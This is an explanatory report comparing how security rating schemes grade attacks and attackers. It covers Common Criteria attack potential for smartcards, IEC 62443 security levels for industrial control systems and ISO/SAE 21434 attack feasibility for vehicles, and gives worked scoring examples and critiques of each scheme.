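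Suppose three weeks of the expert's month went into inventing the method and less than a week into fitting it to the card. Once the method is established, the score for identification time falls from 3 points to 2. The expertise score depends on the card. If its countermeasures are unusual enough that an expert still has to rework the method, the total is 22, which is still Enhanced-Basic. If a proficient attacker can follow the published procedure, the total is 19 and the card resists only Basic attackers.

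Better tools have the same effect without any decision by a certification body. GlobalPlatform scores a side-channel attack with a cheap open-source measuring kit at 17, assuming an expert has to set up the kit. According to the catalogue, an improved kit could reduce the expertise needed and bring the total below 16. If a proficient attacker could replace the expert, the score would be 14, and a chip rated as resistant to Basic attackers would lose its rating.

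None of this changes a certificate automatically. But the European Commission now recognises that a change in the threat environment could require a reassessment even if the product has not changed. If the product fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a narrower or otherwise different scope. A reassessment uses the rating documents in force when it begins, so evaluators rate an old card with the current table. This partly addresses Ruiz Gualda's 2009 complaint that published attacks make certificates out of date, though somebody still has to decide that the threat has changed enough to require a reassessment.

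### Grading equipment by its price

"Specialised" and "bespoke" are vague, so ENISA separates the equipment categories mainly by purchase price, new or refurbished. Equipment is standard up to 10,000 euros, specialised from 10,000 to 200,000 euros, and bespoke above that. A high-end graphics card is standard, a high-end oscilloscope is specialised, and a top-of-the-range focused ion beam, which can cut and add connections inside a chip, is bespoke.

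Fixed thresholds make laboratories more consistent, but they also make the score sensitive to equipment prices. In the side-channel example, suppose the oscilloscope costs 12,000 euros and all the other equipment is already standard. If the oscilloscope's price falls to 9,000 euros, the equipment loses two points in each phase and the total drops from 23 to 19, which moves the card from Enhanced-Basic to Basic. ENISA expects to revise the thresholds as the market changes and allows case-by-case judgment, so a certification body might not accept such an abrupt result.

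Purchase price is also a poor guide to the equipment rating when attackers can rent. ENISA says evaluators might reconsider a "bespoke" label if rental is possible, and GlobalPlatform says they might have to treat rented bespoke equipment as specialised. Reclassifying it in both phases lowers the attack's score by four points. But someone who can operate the machine is often harder to find than the machine itself, and the expertise score is supposed to reflect that.

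Software is harder to rate by price. Complex analysis software that the finder had to write can count as bespoke equipment, even though it has no market price. Evaluators may instead score it as time and expertise, but they may not count it again during exploitation.

### Remote software attacks and chains of flaws

Evaluators now use the smartcard method on phones and other connected devices, partly because few accepted alternatives exist. O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, argued in the May 2026 slides *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that the method fits these devices badly. The slides describe it as built around physical attacks on small devices with simple software. Counting destroyed samples makes sense when an attacker drills into a chip but has little relevance to an attack over a network.

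An expert might spend more than four months on a remote software attack, using public information and an ordinary computer, and then publish a script that a layman can run in minutes. Identification would score 12 (6 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment) and exploitation would score 2, for a total of 14, so the product would get no rating. If the work took seven months, the total would still be 14, but under the general table the attack would score 25 and the product could pass at AVA_VAN.5.

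This low ceiling does little harm for smartcards, because their software is small and ENISA says that a developer must correct any software error the evaluators find before the card can pass. A phone contains far more code, and its maker expects to keep finding and patching errors for years. O'Donoghue also noted that phones often have individual keys, so losing one key compromises only one device, and the serious danger is an attack that scales to many devices.

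Attacks that chain several flaws are also difficult to rate. O'Donoghue gave the example of an attack on a phone's trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that handles secrets. It combined four flaws, each worth 6 to 8 identification points on its own. The rules do not allow evaluators to add these scores, which would total 24 to 32. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a companion document for products such as payment terminals, explains that adding the steps would count the same tools and expertise several times. GlobalPlatform likewise tells evaluators to combine attacks factor by factor. For example, two techniques that take two days each take four days together, which is still under a week.

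The rules do cover attacks in several parts, so the claim in the slides that the method does not really consider them is too strong, but the resulting scores are odd. If each of the four flaws took one expert up to a week with standard equipment, each would score 8 for identification (2 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment). The whole chain would take up to four weeks, which is still under a month, and would score 9, so the last three flaws together would add only one point.

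The ban on adding makes sense for expertise, because an expert learns the trade only once. But the table has no row for the difficulty of making the flaws work together. According to O'Donoghue, most vulnerabilities are not exploitable, and an attacker who cannot control what the device executes will probably just crash it. According to the slides, successful remote attacks on these protected areas are also rare in the field, and almost all the known examples use several flaws. Rarity is weaker evidence of difficulty, because attackers may have easier targets or may keep their successes secret. Once somebody has built and shared a working chain of flaws, a low exploitation score is accurate for every phone that still lacks the patch.

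O'Donoghue's group is drafting ratings for software. The draft levels depend on how well the attacker knows the target and how much time they have, and agentic AI is listed as a new topic under time. The group has not decided how to treat preconditions, such as a victim having to open a file, or whether they belong in the rating at all. The slides describe that condition as affecting the probability of an attack.

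## Security levels for industrial control systems in IEC 62443

A Common Criteria certificate covers a single product, but a factory or waterworks may run on hundreds of products from different makers, some of them decades old. The IEC 62443 series, which IEC develops jointly with the International Society of Automation (ISA), grades the security of whole plants as well as the products inside them. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview of the series, explains that the committee first considered ordinary IT security standards and found them insufficient, because an attack on a control system can kill people or damage the environment as well as leak data.

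The IEC 62443 series has four security levels (SLs), each defined by the type of attacker the plant should withstand. Owners use the levels to specify how much protection they want, and manufacturers use them to describe how much their products can provide.

### The attackers behind the four levels

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
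| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

SL 0 means no requirements. At SL 1, the violator might be an operator who changes a setting on the wrong machine. In the documentation for its PLCnext control platform, the automation supplier Phoenix Contact describes SL 2 attackers as internet users without detailed knowledge of the plant, who often run automated tools against many plants at once. It describes SL 3 attackers as experts who develop targeted attacks for profit. SL 4 fits a government-backed group.

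The security level definitions contain no figures. The Common Criteria distinguish one month of work from two, but "moderate" resources in IEC 62443 could mean twenty thousand euros or two million.

SL 2 to SL 4 also cover only three of the 36 attacker profiles that the table's grades allow (two grades of means, three of resources, two of skills and three of motivation). A dismissed control engineer whose old password still works, for example, has specific skills and a strong motive, but few resources and simple means. This attacker rates SL 4 by motivation, at least SL 3 by skills and SL 2 by means and resources, so the plant's assessor has to decide which column matters most.

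SL 1, the lowest level of protection, is supposed to be enough for unintentional violations, which makes sense only if the people who commit them have little ability. ISAGCA leaves these people's means, resources and skills blank, while *The Essential Guide To ISA IEC 62443*, from the security vendor Waterfall Security, lists simple means, low resources and generic skills. The assumption of little ability is reasonable for a visitor who leans on a keyboard, but less so for a controls engineer who loads the wrong program into a running machine, since that engineer has expert knowledge, the right tools and full access. Requiring a second person's approval for actions with serious consequences might catch the mistake, but the standard requires this only at SL 4. The assumption could fit an AI system even less well, because such a system may combine great ability with no intention to do harm.

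### Zones, conduits and the seven requirements

An emergency shutdown system usually needs stronger protection than a canteen's stock system. IEC 62443 therefore has owners divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the communication channels between zones. Part 3-2, which covers risk assessment, requires or recommends separating control equipment from business systems. It also requires or recommends separating safety equipment, wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices reached over external networks. Separation also limits how far an intruder can get after breaking into one zone.

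Each zone and conduit gets its own target in seven areas, which the series calls foundational requirements:

1. identification and authentication control (who or what is connecting)
2. use control (what each user may do)
3. system integrity (preventing unauthorised changes)
4. data confidentiality
5. restricted data flow (keeping networks apart)
6. timely response to events (recording and reporting violations)
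7. resource availability (keeping essential functions running)

Strictly speaking, a zone's security level is a vector of seven numbers, one for each area. IEC gives the example SL = (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) for a zone where confidentiality matters little, and another example with lower levels, SL = (2, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0). A brochure that advertises "SL 3" without naming an area omits most of this information.

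The standard uses the same numbers in three ways. The target level (SL-T) is what the owner wants for a zone, based on a risk assessment. The capability level (SL-C) is what a product can provide if installed and configured properly. The achieved level (SL-A) is what the plant actually has, which the owner can measure only once the plant is running.

### User authentication from SL 1 to SL 4

Part 3-3 lists the functions each level requires of complete control systems, and Part 4-2 does the same for components such as controllers and network switches. Each list consists of basic requirements and enhancements, and every level includes a defined selection of both. The table shows the requirement to identify and authenticate human users across the levels. It uses the wording for components in CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft European amendment to Part 4-2.

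| Level | Complete control system | Component |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Identify and authenticate all human users | The same, and shared accounts are acceptable |
| SL 2 | Identify each user individually | The same |
| SL 3 | Also require multifactor authentication over untrusted networks | Also require multifactor authentication on every external interface open to people |
| SL 4 | Require multifactor authentication over all networks | Nothing further |

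A control room where everyone logs in as "operator" can pass at SL 1. At SL 2, each operator needs a personal account, so that the records show who opened a valve. SL 3 requires multifactor authentication for access from outside, for example a password and a code from a separate device, so a thief who steals a password from a maintenance company can't get in with it alone. At every level, access control must not block essential functions, because an operator in an emergency may not have time to find a token.

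The assumed attacker becomes stronger at each level, but the required security functions don't always become stronger too. For a component, the multifactor authentication requirement is identical at SL 3 and SL 4, even though the attacker's resources grow from moderate to extended. CENELEC also mentions text messages as one possible factor, and a well-resourced attacker may be able to intercept those. Other requirements cover the strength of passwords, certificates and keys, so an SL 4 product may still be stronger overall. But the committee judged multifactor authentication suitable for SL 4 without anyone having calculated that it stops an attacker with "extended" resources.

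### A worked example with seven numbers

Suppose a small waterworks adds chlorine to drinking water. The owner divides it into an office zone, a control zone with the dosing controllers, and a safety zone that closes the chlorine valve if the concentration rises too high. For the control zone, the owner worries about false commands and loss of control, but the dosing figures are hardly secret. Two manufacturers offer controllers:

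| Area | Target | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Use control | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| System integrity | 3 | **2** | **2** |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Restricted data flow | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Timely response to events | 2 | **1** | 3 |
| Resource availability | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Controller A misses the target in two areas and controller B in one. B's levels add up to 20, against 17 for the target, and its lowest level is higher than the target's lowest, but it still misses the target on integrity. Extra confidentiality doesn't stop somebody from altering a dosing command, so an average or a minimum would mislead the owner, who has to compare the vectors one area at a time.

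The owner can still choose controller B because IEC 62443 allows compensating countermeasures, which are protections outside the product that supply a missing function. If B lacks only a cryptographic check on its messages, the owner might add a gateway that performs the check and document the gateway in the design. This rule is important in old plants, where replacing every controller could mean a long shutdown.

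A year later, an auditor finds that the operators share one account because switching users between tasks is inconvenient. The zone's achieved level for identification and authentication is now 1, although the target and the product's capability are both 3.

Part 2-2, published as IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), adds a rating for this kind of problem. Assessors first decide whether the plant's measures can fulfil a requirement, with no partial credit. They then grade how reliably staff carry out the related procedures, on a maturity scale from 1 to 4. If the procedures reach maturity 3, the plant's rating equals the requirement's security level. Below that, the rating is "not defined", however good the equipment is. For example, a firewall that passed on the first day receives no rating if nobody can show that staff manage its settings consistently.

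### Meeting a list versus surviving an attack

Under IEC 62443, the security level depends on whether the listed functions are present, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory attacks the product and scores the attacks that succeed, as the AVA_VAN requirements demand. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), the current text of Part 3-3, describes how engineers use the requirements as a checklist for each zone and then check the design for completeness to determine its achieved levels. It specifies which functions a system needs, and suppliers decide how to build them.

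The two approaches can reach different results when a product has the required function but also has a bug. For example, a controller might have multifactor authentication on every interface and a programming error that lets a specially formed message skip the login. A checklist assessor could find the authentication present and working. A Common Criteria evaluator who found the error would rate the attack potential needed to exploit it, and a low rating would fail the product.

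Manufacturers that follow IEC 62443 must look for such errors. Part 4-1 sets rules for secure development, including vulnerability and penetration testing. ISAGCA describes a certification programme, ISASecure, that requires a component to meet Part 4-2 and its maker to follow Part 4-1. A certified product has therefore probably had some attacks tried on it, but the difficulty of those attacks does not determine its security level.

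The checklist has practical advantages. Two assessors are more likely to agree that a product has individual accounts than that an attack needs an "expert", and an integrator can combine lists from fifty suppliers without repeating fifty evaluations. But the checklist only weakly connects the level to the attacker in its definition. Part 3-3 defines a security level as a measure of confidence that a system is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended, and a list of functions is only modest evidence of that. If attackers get better tools, a product that met the SL 3 list still meets it and keeps the same label, even though the attackers it can withstand have changed.

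### Whether consequences should set the level

Suppose a researcher publishes a working exploit for a common safety controller, and a curious teenager runs it against a chemical plant. The controller freezes, a vessel overheats and a worker dies. The teenager had generic skills, low resources and little motivation, and so fits SL 2 on three of the four criteria. But the exploit was built with the researcher's skill, so security functions chosen for attackers with "simple means" may not stop it. An owner who aimed for SL 2 because only amateurs seemed interested in the plant would have protected it too weakly.

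Waterfall Security concludes that consequences should determine the level. Its guide contrasts a small gin distillery with a 600-megawatt power station. Losing its one batch a year could bankrupt the distillery, but a wrecked turbine or a regional blackout endangers the public, so the power station needs the higher level whoever the attacker is. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* reports that many corporations already use a scale of this kind:

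| Level | Consequence-based meaning |
|---|---|
| SL 0 | No requirements |
| SL 1 | Mild inconvenience, such as a nuisance alarm |
| SL 2 | Slower production, lower quality or higher maintenance costs |
| SL 3 | Production stops or equipment is damaged |
| SL 4 | Risk of death or destruction of major equipment |

Companies can put a cost on these outcomes and compare them with their other risks. A consequence scale also accounts for measures that remove the hazard. The consultancy Kenexis notes that if mechanical safeguards are extensive enough that no cybersecurity is needed, the control system technically does not have to use passwords. A relief valve that no computer can hold shut protects equally well whatever the attacker's capability.

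Defenders of the existing levels can reply that the risk assessment already accounts for consequences. Under Part 3-2, the owner makes an initial estimate of the risk, divides the plant into zones and conduits, and compares the risk with what the company will tolerate. If the risk is too high, the owner carries out a more detailed assessment and sets a target for each zone. The chemical plant's owner should therefore choose a high target because someone could die, even if no skilled attacker has shown an interest. Waterfall Security accepts that a paragraph in Part 1-1, which covers concepts, bases the target on both likelihood and consequences, but complains that practitioners forget it and read only the attacker descriptions in Part 3-3.

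This reply is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how to get from the assessment to the level. Part 3-2 does not prescribe a method, so assessors have no standard rule for converting "one possible death" into "sophisticated means with moderate resources". Two competent assessors could therefore set different targets for the same plant. Using the same four labels for both scales adds to the confusion, because a supplier uses "SL 3" to describe an attacker, while the customer may use it to describe a production stoppage.

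Engineers also need some idea of what attackers can do, because knowing that an explosion is possible helps them decide how much protection is worth paying for but not which protection to choose. Multifactor authentication, for example, helps against stolen passwords but not against a flaw that bypasses the login. Even the distillery example relies on information about attackers, since Waterfall Security describes the distillery's owners as more worried about local competitors and ransomware gangs than about foreign states. It is more sensible to set the strength of protection according to the consequences, then choose specific measures based on attackers' abilities.

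### Motivation as a judgment about likelihood

The Common Criteria leave motivation out of their points table, but IEC 62443 includes it in the definitions of its security levels. This brings back part of the question of how likely an attack is, which grading by effort was supposed to avoid. For example, two identical pumping stations might supply a suburb and a naval base. The same attack would work on both, and the same functions would stop it. If the owner sets SL 2 for the suburb's station and SL 4 for the base's because a foreign state has more reason to attack the base, the difference reflects a judgment about how likely a determined attempt is.

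Motivation also has some effect on effort, but in the table of levels it rises exactly in step with resources. SL 2, SL 3 and SL 4 would be just as distinct without the motivation column, which adds only a judgment about intent.

Attacker motivation is the factor that can change fastest. A strike or a war can make an indifferent group highly motivated within days, while control equipment stays in service for many years and owners may wait a long time for a maintenance shutdown. An owner who chose SL 2 because they thought nobody would bother to attack has few quick ways to correct the mistake.

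### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Some specialists want to replace the definition of the levels. In Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World*, Sinclair Koelemij, a reviewer of the original Part 3-3, recalls an expert group that drew up four alternative definitions, two of them based on risk. Most members agreed that the existing wording needed to change, and the group seemed to clearly prefer defining levels by risk reduction. An IEC representative hesitated because the change to the standard would be substantial. Waterfall Security reports that Eric Cosman, chair of the ISA committee, spoke of a revision of Part 3-3 in which the levels were under review.

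That revision had not appeared by June 2025, when ISAGCA still listed the 2013 edition of Part 3-3. Part 2-2 came out in March 2025 and kept the old definition, with a note that it "is expected to evolve". ISA released its own version as a technical report in December, according to Automation World's *ISA Releases New Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Control Systems Protection* (2025).

The European draft amendment to Part 4-2 goes further by defining a security level as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, wrote the draft to match the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. SL 3, for instance, now means a reduced risk of misuse by attackers with moderate resources and specific skills, rather than protection against them. This claim is more modest and probably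 more honest. Unlike a safety integrity level, a security level still doesn't quantify the risk reduction. The descriptions of the attackers, including their motivation, remain almost unchanged.

The draft also moves some way towards the Common Criteria. It adds a mandatory evaluation method, borrows the definitions of "check" and "examine" from the Common Criteria methodology, and introduces security test grades, which are defined sets of tests with pass criteria. Manufacturers would have to pass all the applicable tests, yet the annex containing them is labelled "informative". CENELEC will presumably have to resolve this inconsistency.

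The public enquiry on the draft closed on 5 June 2026. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), the project's public record, lists publication for August 2027. IEC is also preparing second editions of Parts 4-1 and 4-2, according to *The CRA Timeline* (2026), a chart from the certification company exida. Until those texts are final, a product's security level refers to the older lists of functions, and a buyer should ask which edition the certificate used.

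## Attack feasibility ratings for road vehicles in ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 gives more detail than IEC 62443, which leaves plant owners to work out how a risk assessment leads to a security level. The ISO/SAE procedure, called a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), combines how easy each attack is with how much harm it would do into a risk value from 1 to 5.

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 155 makes risk assessment mandatory. A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system and obtain approval for each vehicle type, and the approval authority reviews the risk assessment (Song, Woo and colleagues, *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers*, 2026). In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all newly registered vehicles since July 2024 (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, *In-depth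 exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*). Most manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that their assessments are adequate, and they pass its requirements on to their suppliers.

### From an asset to a risk value

A telematics unit connects a car to the mobile network, for example to make emergency calls. Suppose someone breaks into it remotely and uses it to reach the brakes. The first three steps in the table adapt an example from *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023).

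| Step | Brake example |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify assets and damage scenarios | The asset is the messages that command the brakes. If someone tampers with them, the car may brake fully at high speed and cause a collision. |
| 2. Identify threat scenarios | An attacker forges brake messages. |
| 3. Rate the impact | Severe, because people could die. |
| 4. Analyse attack paths | The attacker enters the telematics unit over the mobile network, gets past the car's internal gateway and sends forged messages to the brake controller. |
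| 5. Rate attack feasibility | High, medium, low or very low, depending on the method. |
| 6. Determine the risk value | A number from 1 to 5. |
| 7. Decide on treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. |

Impact means harm to road users, which can affect their safety, finances, privacy or the operation of the vehicle. If several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard suggests using the path with the highest feasibility, much as the successful attack that requires the least attack potential determines a Common Criteria rating.

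Companies may choose their own formula for the risk value. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the standard's example matrix:

| Attack feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The brake attack has a severe impact, so its risk value could be anything from 2 to 5, depending only on its feasibility. The standard doesn't set a risk value above which a company must act, and Costantino and colleagues warn that two companies could treat the same risk on the same kind of component differently.

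### High feasibility means low effort

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines attack feasibility as the "ease of successfully carrying out" an attack path. This reverses the direction of the Common Criteria scale, where a high rating means that an attack is hard. The underlying points are the same:

| Total points | Attack potential needed (Common Criteria) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
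|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

A laboratory that evaluates chips might therefore report that an attack needs "High" attack potential, and the carmaker that buys the chip should rate the attack's feasibility as "low". This reversal confuses people. Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021), in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, found that newcomers to an older automotive method often had trouble because its higher threat levels had lower numerical values.

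Car engineers need the reversed scale because ISO/SAE 21434 puts feasibility where an ordinary risk matrix puts likelihood. The standard defines risk in terms of feasibility and impact, without estimating how often attacks will occur. Some users still treat feasibility and likelihood as the same thing. Abouelnaga and Jakobs, for example, refer to the "likelihood" of an attack path when they explain the matrix. In the railway specification CLC/TS 50701, "likelihood" is the official name of a number that engineers calculate from how exposed a system is and how much effort its weaknesses take to exploit.

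### Three ways to rate feasibility

Annex G of the standard gives examples of three methods. The first adds up points for the five factors that the Common Criteria use. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, one month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
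| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

The main change from the Common Criteria table is in elapsed time. The Common Criteria have separate rows for two, three, four and five months, but the automotive table goes from one month straight to six. An attack that takes an expert four weeks and has no other special requirements scores 10, which is high feasibility. If it takes five weeks, the score rises to 23 and the rating drops past medium to low.

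Published versions of these values differ, so anyone copying them should check where they come from. Unger and colleagues also give 17 points for up to six months, but Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10 in their description of an earlier research project, EVITA. *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, a conference paper by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, gives only 4 points for six months and attributes the scale to a table "I.7" in the standard. The published standard ends at Annex H, so that table presumably comes from a draft.

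The second method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scheme for rating software flaws. It multiplies four weights:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V is the attack vector, or how close the attacker must be. It is 0.85 for an attack over a network, 0.62 from an adjacent network, 0.55 with local access and 0.20 with physical access. C is the complexity of the attack (0.77 if low, 0.44 if high). P covers the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U covers whether a user has to do something. Each is 0.85 when nothing is required. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 0.75 as the highest value of V, but V must be 0.85 to produce the maximum E of 3.89 that Breier and Hou report for a network attack.

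The exploitability value E ranges from 0.12 to 3.89, and a value of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. That band covers about a quarter of the range. If the other bands are equally wide, low ends at about 2.0 and medium at about 2.95.

The third method rates attack feasibility using only the attack vector. Feasibility is high for a network attack, medium for an adjacent one, low for a local one and very low for a physical one. Engineers can apply this method early, when they know a system's connections but little about its design.

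### The telematics attack rated three ways

Suppose one expert needs up to six months to find the flaws and build the attack on the telematics unit, using public information and ordinary equipment, with unlimited access over the network. The attack potential score is 17 for time plus 6 for expertise, or 23, which means low feasibility. Under CVSS, the attack has high complexity but requires no privileges or action by the driver, so E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22, which means medium feasibility. Based on attack vector alone, feasibility is high.

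An attacker could also send the same forged messages from a small transmitter plugged into the diagnostic port in the cabin. If nothing filters messages from that port, a proficient attacker might prepare this in a week with standard equipment and "moderate" access to the victim's car. This path scores 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 points, which is high feasibility. Both other methods rate it very low, and its CVSS value is only 0.91 even with low complexity.

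| Method | Remote path | Risk value | Diagnostic port | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | High | 5 | Very low | 2 |
| CVSS | 2.22, medium | 4 | 0.91, very low | 2 |
| Attack potential | 23 points, low | 3 | 8 points, high | 5 |

The threat scenario takes the higher value in each row, so its risk is 5, 4 and 5 for the three methods. The first and last methods give the same risk for opposite reasons. A team using the attack vector would harden the telematics unit first, while a team using attack potential would start with the diagnostic port.

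Attack potential also depends heavily on small judgments. If the remote attack takes experts from two fields instead of one, it scores 25 and its risk value drops to 2. If somebody then publishes the method and a proficient attacker can repeat it within a week, the attack scores 4 and its risk value rises to 5.

Costantino and colleagues cite an earlier study of Annex G that concluded that the three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable, and that treating them as if they were could lead to badly informed decisions. Song and colleagues report that suppliers often use different TARA methods, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to combine their results for the whole vehicle.

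### Attacks that need physical access

The attack vector method assumes that physical attacks are hard. This may be reasonable for a server in a locked room, but cars are parked on the street, and their owners sometimes want to attack them. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez et al., 2023) gives the example of owners who pay to have engine controllers reprogrammed to gain power or avoid emission controls. These attackers have free access to the car and as much time as they like. The method rates such tampering as hardly feasible, although industry data show that it is common.

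Even the choice of attack vector can be unclear. Oberti and colleagues describe attacks through the diagnostic port as physical in one place and local in another. Classifying the brake attack as local instead of physical would by itself raise its feasibility rating from very low to low and its risk value from 2 to 3.

Breier and Hou show that the problem is built into two of the methods. With a physical vector, E cannot exceed 0.91 whatever the other weights are, so CVSS never rates a physical attack above very low. Extracting a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debugging port therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from a well-tested secure chip. Yet UN Regulation No. 155 lists key extraction and leftover debugging ports among the threats that manufacturers must consider.

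Attack potential can distinguish the two cases, but Breier and Hou found that its result depends more on assumptions about the attacker than on the chip. Their most striking example is an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a controller while it checks whether its software is genuine. The controller is the same throughout:

| Attacker | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, with unlimited access | 27 | Very low |
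| Repeats a known attack on their own car | 11 | High |
| Repeats it during a workshop visit | 15 | Medium |
| Repeats it secretly on someone else's car | 21 | Low |

The first two rows differ because smartcard evaluators score finding an attack and repeating it separately, while ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Breier and Hou propose rating the attacker who repeats a known method, since cars stay on the road for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. They would also give a chip no credit for resisting an attack until the supplier provides evidence. They would accept only reviewable test results if the attack has major or severe impact and could either spread to other vehicles or defeat a check that other protections rely on.

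This would raise many ratings and probably annoy suppliers, but it is sensible to require proof for a "very low" rating, which implies that the hardware is strong. The attack vector method does not require anyone to check this. Breier and Hou also looked at ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. These results suggest that engineers should close open ports before paying for laboratory tests of the cryptography, although ten published studies are not a representative sample of real attacks.

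### HEAVENS and the attempt to align the schemes

Several vehicle companies were already using the HEAVENS method when the standard appeared. It rates expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment from 0 to 3 each and leaves out elapsed time. Lautenbach and colleagues identified 12 changes that HEAVENS needed to fit ISO/SAE 21434, such as adding damage scenarios and attack paths, and five more to fix problems that users had reported. One of the five splits the window of opportunity into how close the attacker must get and how long the target is exposed, because teams had argued at length about what the factor meant.

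The result, HEAVENS 2.0, meets the standard's requirements for risk assessment, but its ratings can still differ greatly from those of the attack potential method. HEAVENS 2.0 gives more points to easier attacks, so the remote attack on the telematics unit gets 1 for expertise and 3 for each of the other three factors. The total is 10 out of 12, or 0.83, which is high feasibility. The attack potential method rated the same attack's feasibility as low because 17 of its 23 points came from the six months of work.

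Lautenbach and colleagues argue that time can be left out because the other four factors already reflect it. This is plausible for an attack that needs custom equipment or secret documents, which take time to obtain. The argument is weak for an attack that takes an expert a long time but requires only a laptop.

HEAVENS 2.0 also has a stricter risk matrix. A severe impact with very low feasibility has a risk value of 3, compared with 2 in the standard's example matrix. Lautenbach and colleagues consider values of 1 and 2 acceptable in most cases. A company that applied this rule of thumb to the standard's matrix could therefore accept a potentially fatal attack that would be flagged for treatment under HEAVENS 2.0.

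At the DVCon Europe conference in 2025, Röttgermann and colleagues from the certification company exida presented a test of whether the original HEAVENS could substitute for attack potential. They merged the top two of HEAVENS' five levels to match the standard's four, and because HEAVENS has no value for time, they set the time points at half the sum of the other four factors. Across all 256 combinations of those four factors, they reported that the HEAVENS rating was the same in 189 cases, higher in 55 and lower in 12, and never differed by more than one level.

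The tables printed in the paper do not produce these numbers. For example, a layman with standard equipment who needs strictly confidential information and has "difficult" access scores 3 + 3 = 6 in HEAVENS, which is medium. On attack potential, the same attacker scores 11 + 10 + 10.5 (for time) = 31.5, which is very low, two levels away. Of the 256 combinations, 150 reach 25 points and rate very low on attack potential, but at most 35 reach the lowest HEAVENS level, so the two ratings must differ for at least 115. Either the calculation used other values or the reported counts are wrong.

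Even with correct counts, the comparison could not include an attack that is slow but otherwise easy, because it derives the time points from the other four factors. The remote attack on the telematics unit would get 3 points for time instead of 17, for a total of 9, and both methods would rate it high. Röttgermann and colleagues regard not having to estimate time as an advantage, and it does make the rating quicker, but it also hides the cases where the two methods differ most.

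### Assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility

The standard's informative Annex E describes cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) from 1 to 4. A CAL sets how thoroughly engineers carry out their security work, for instance how many kinds of test they run. It does not grade the attacker a car should withstand. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) explains how the levels reach suppliers. Engineers assign a CAL to each security goal, the requirements derived from that goal inherit it, and a component with several requirements takes the highest CAL among them.

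The example in Annex E derives the CAL from the impact and the attack vector, so it also underrates physical attacks. A physical attack gets CAL1 for moderate or major impact and CAL2 for severe impact. The attack using the transmitter in the diagnostic port would therefore get only CAL2, even though it is the easiest way to reach the brakes.

A new document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is meant to develop the idea. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes a draft with three levels: basic, intermediate and advanced. Wooderson shows how these levels could determine who carries out a security assessment. The lowest level would require no assessment, the middle level an assessor from outside the development team, and the highest an assessor whose management and resources are independent of the department.

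The draft also introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF), the feasibility rating a component should have once its protections are in place. TAF is closer to the AVA_VAN levels of the Common Criteria because it sets how hard an attack on the supplier's component must be. For example, a manufacturer might set a target of "low" for the remote path to the brakes, which means at least 20 points. If a published method has reduced that attack to 4 points, the supplier's protections must add at least 16.

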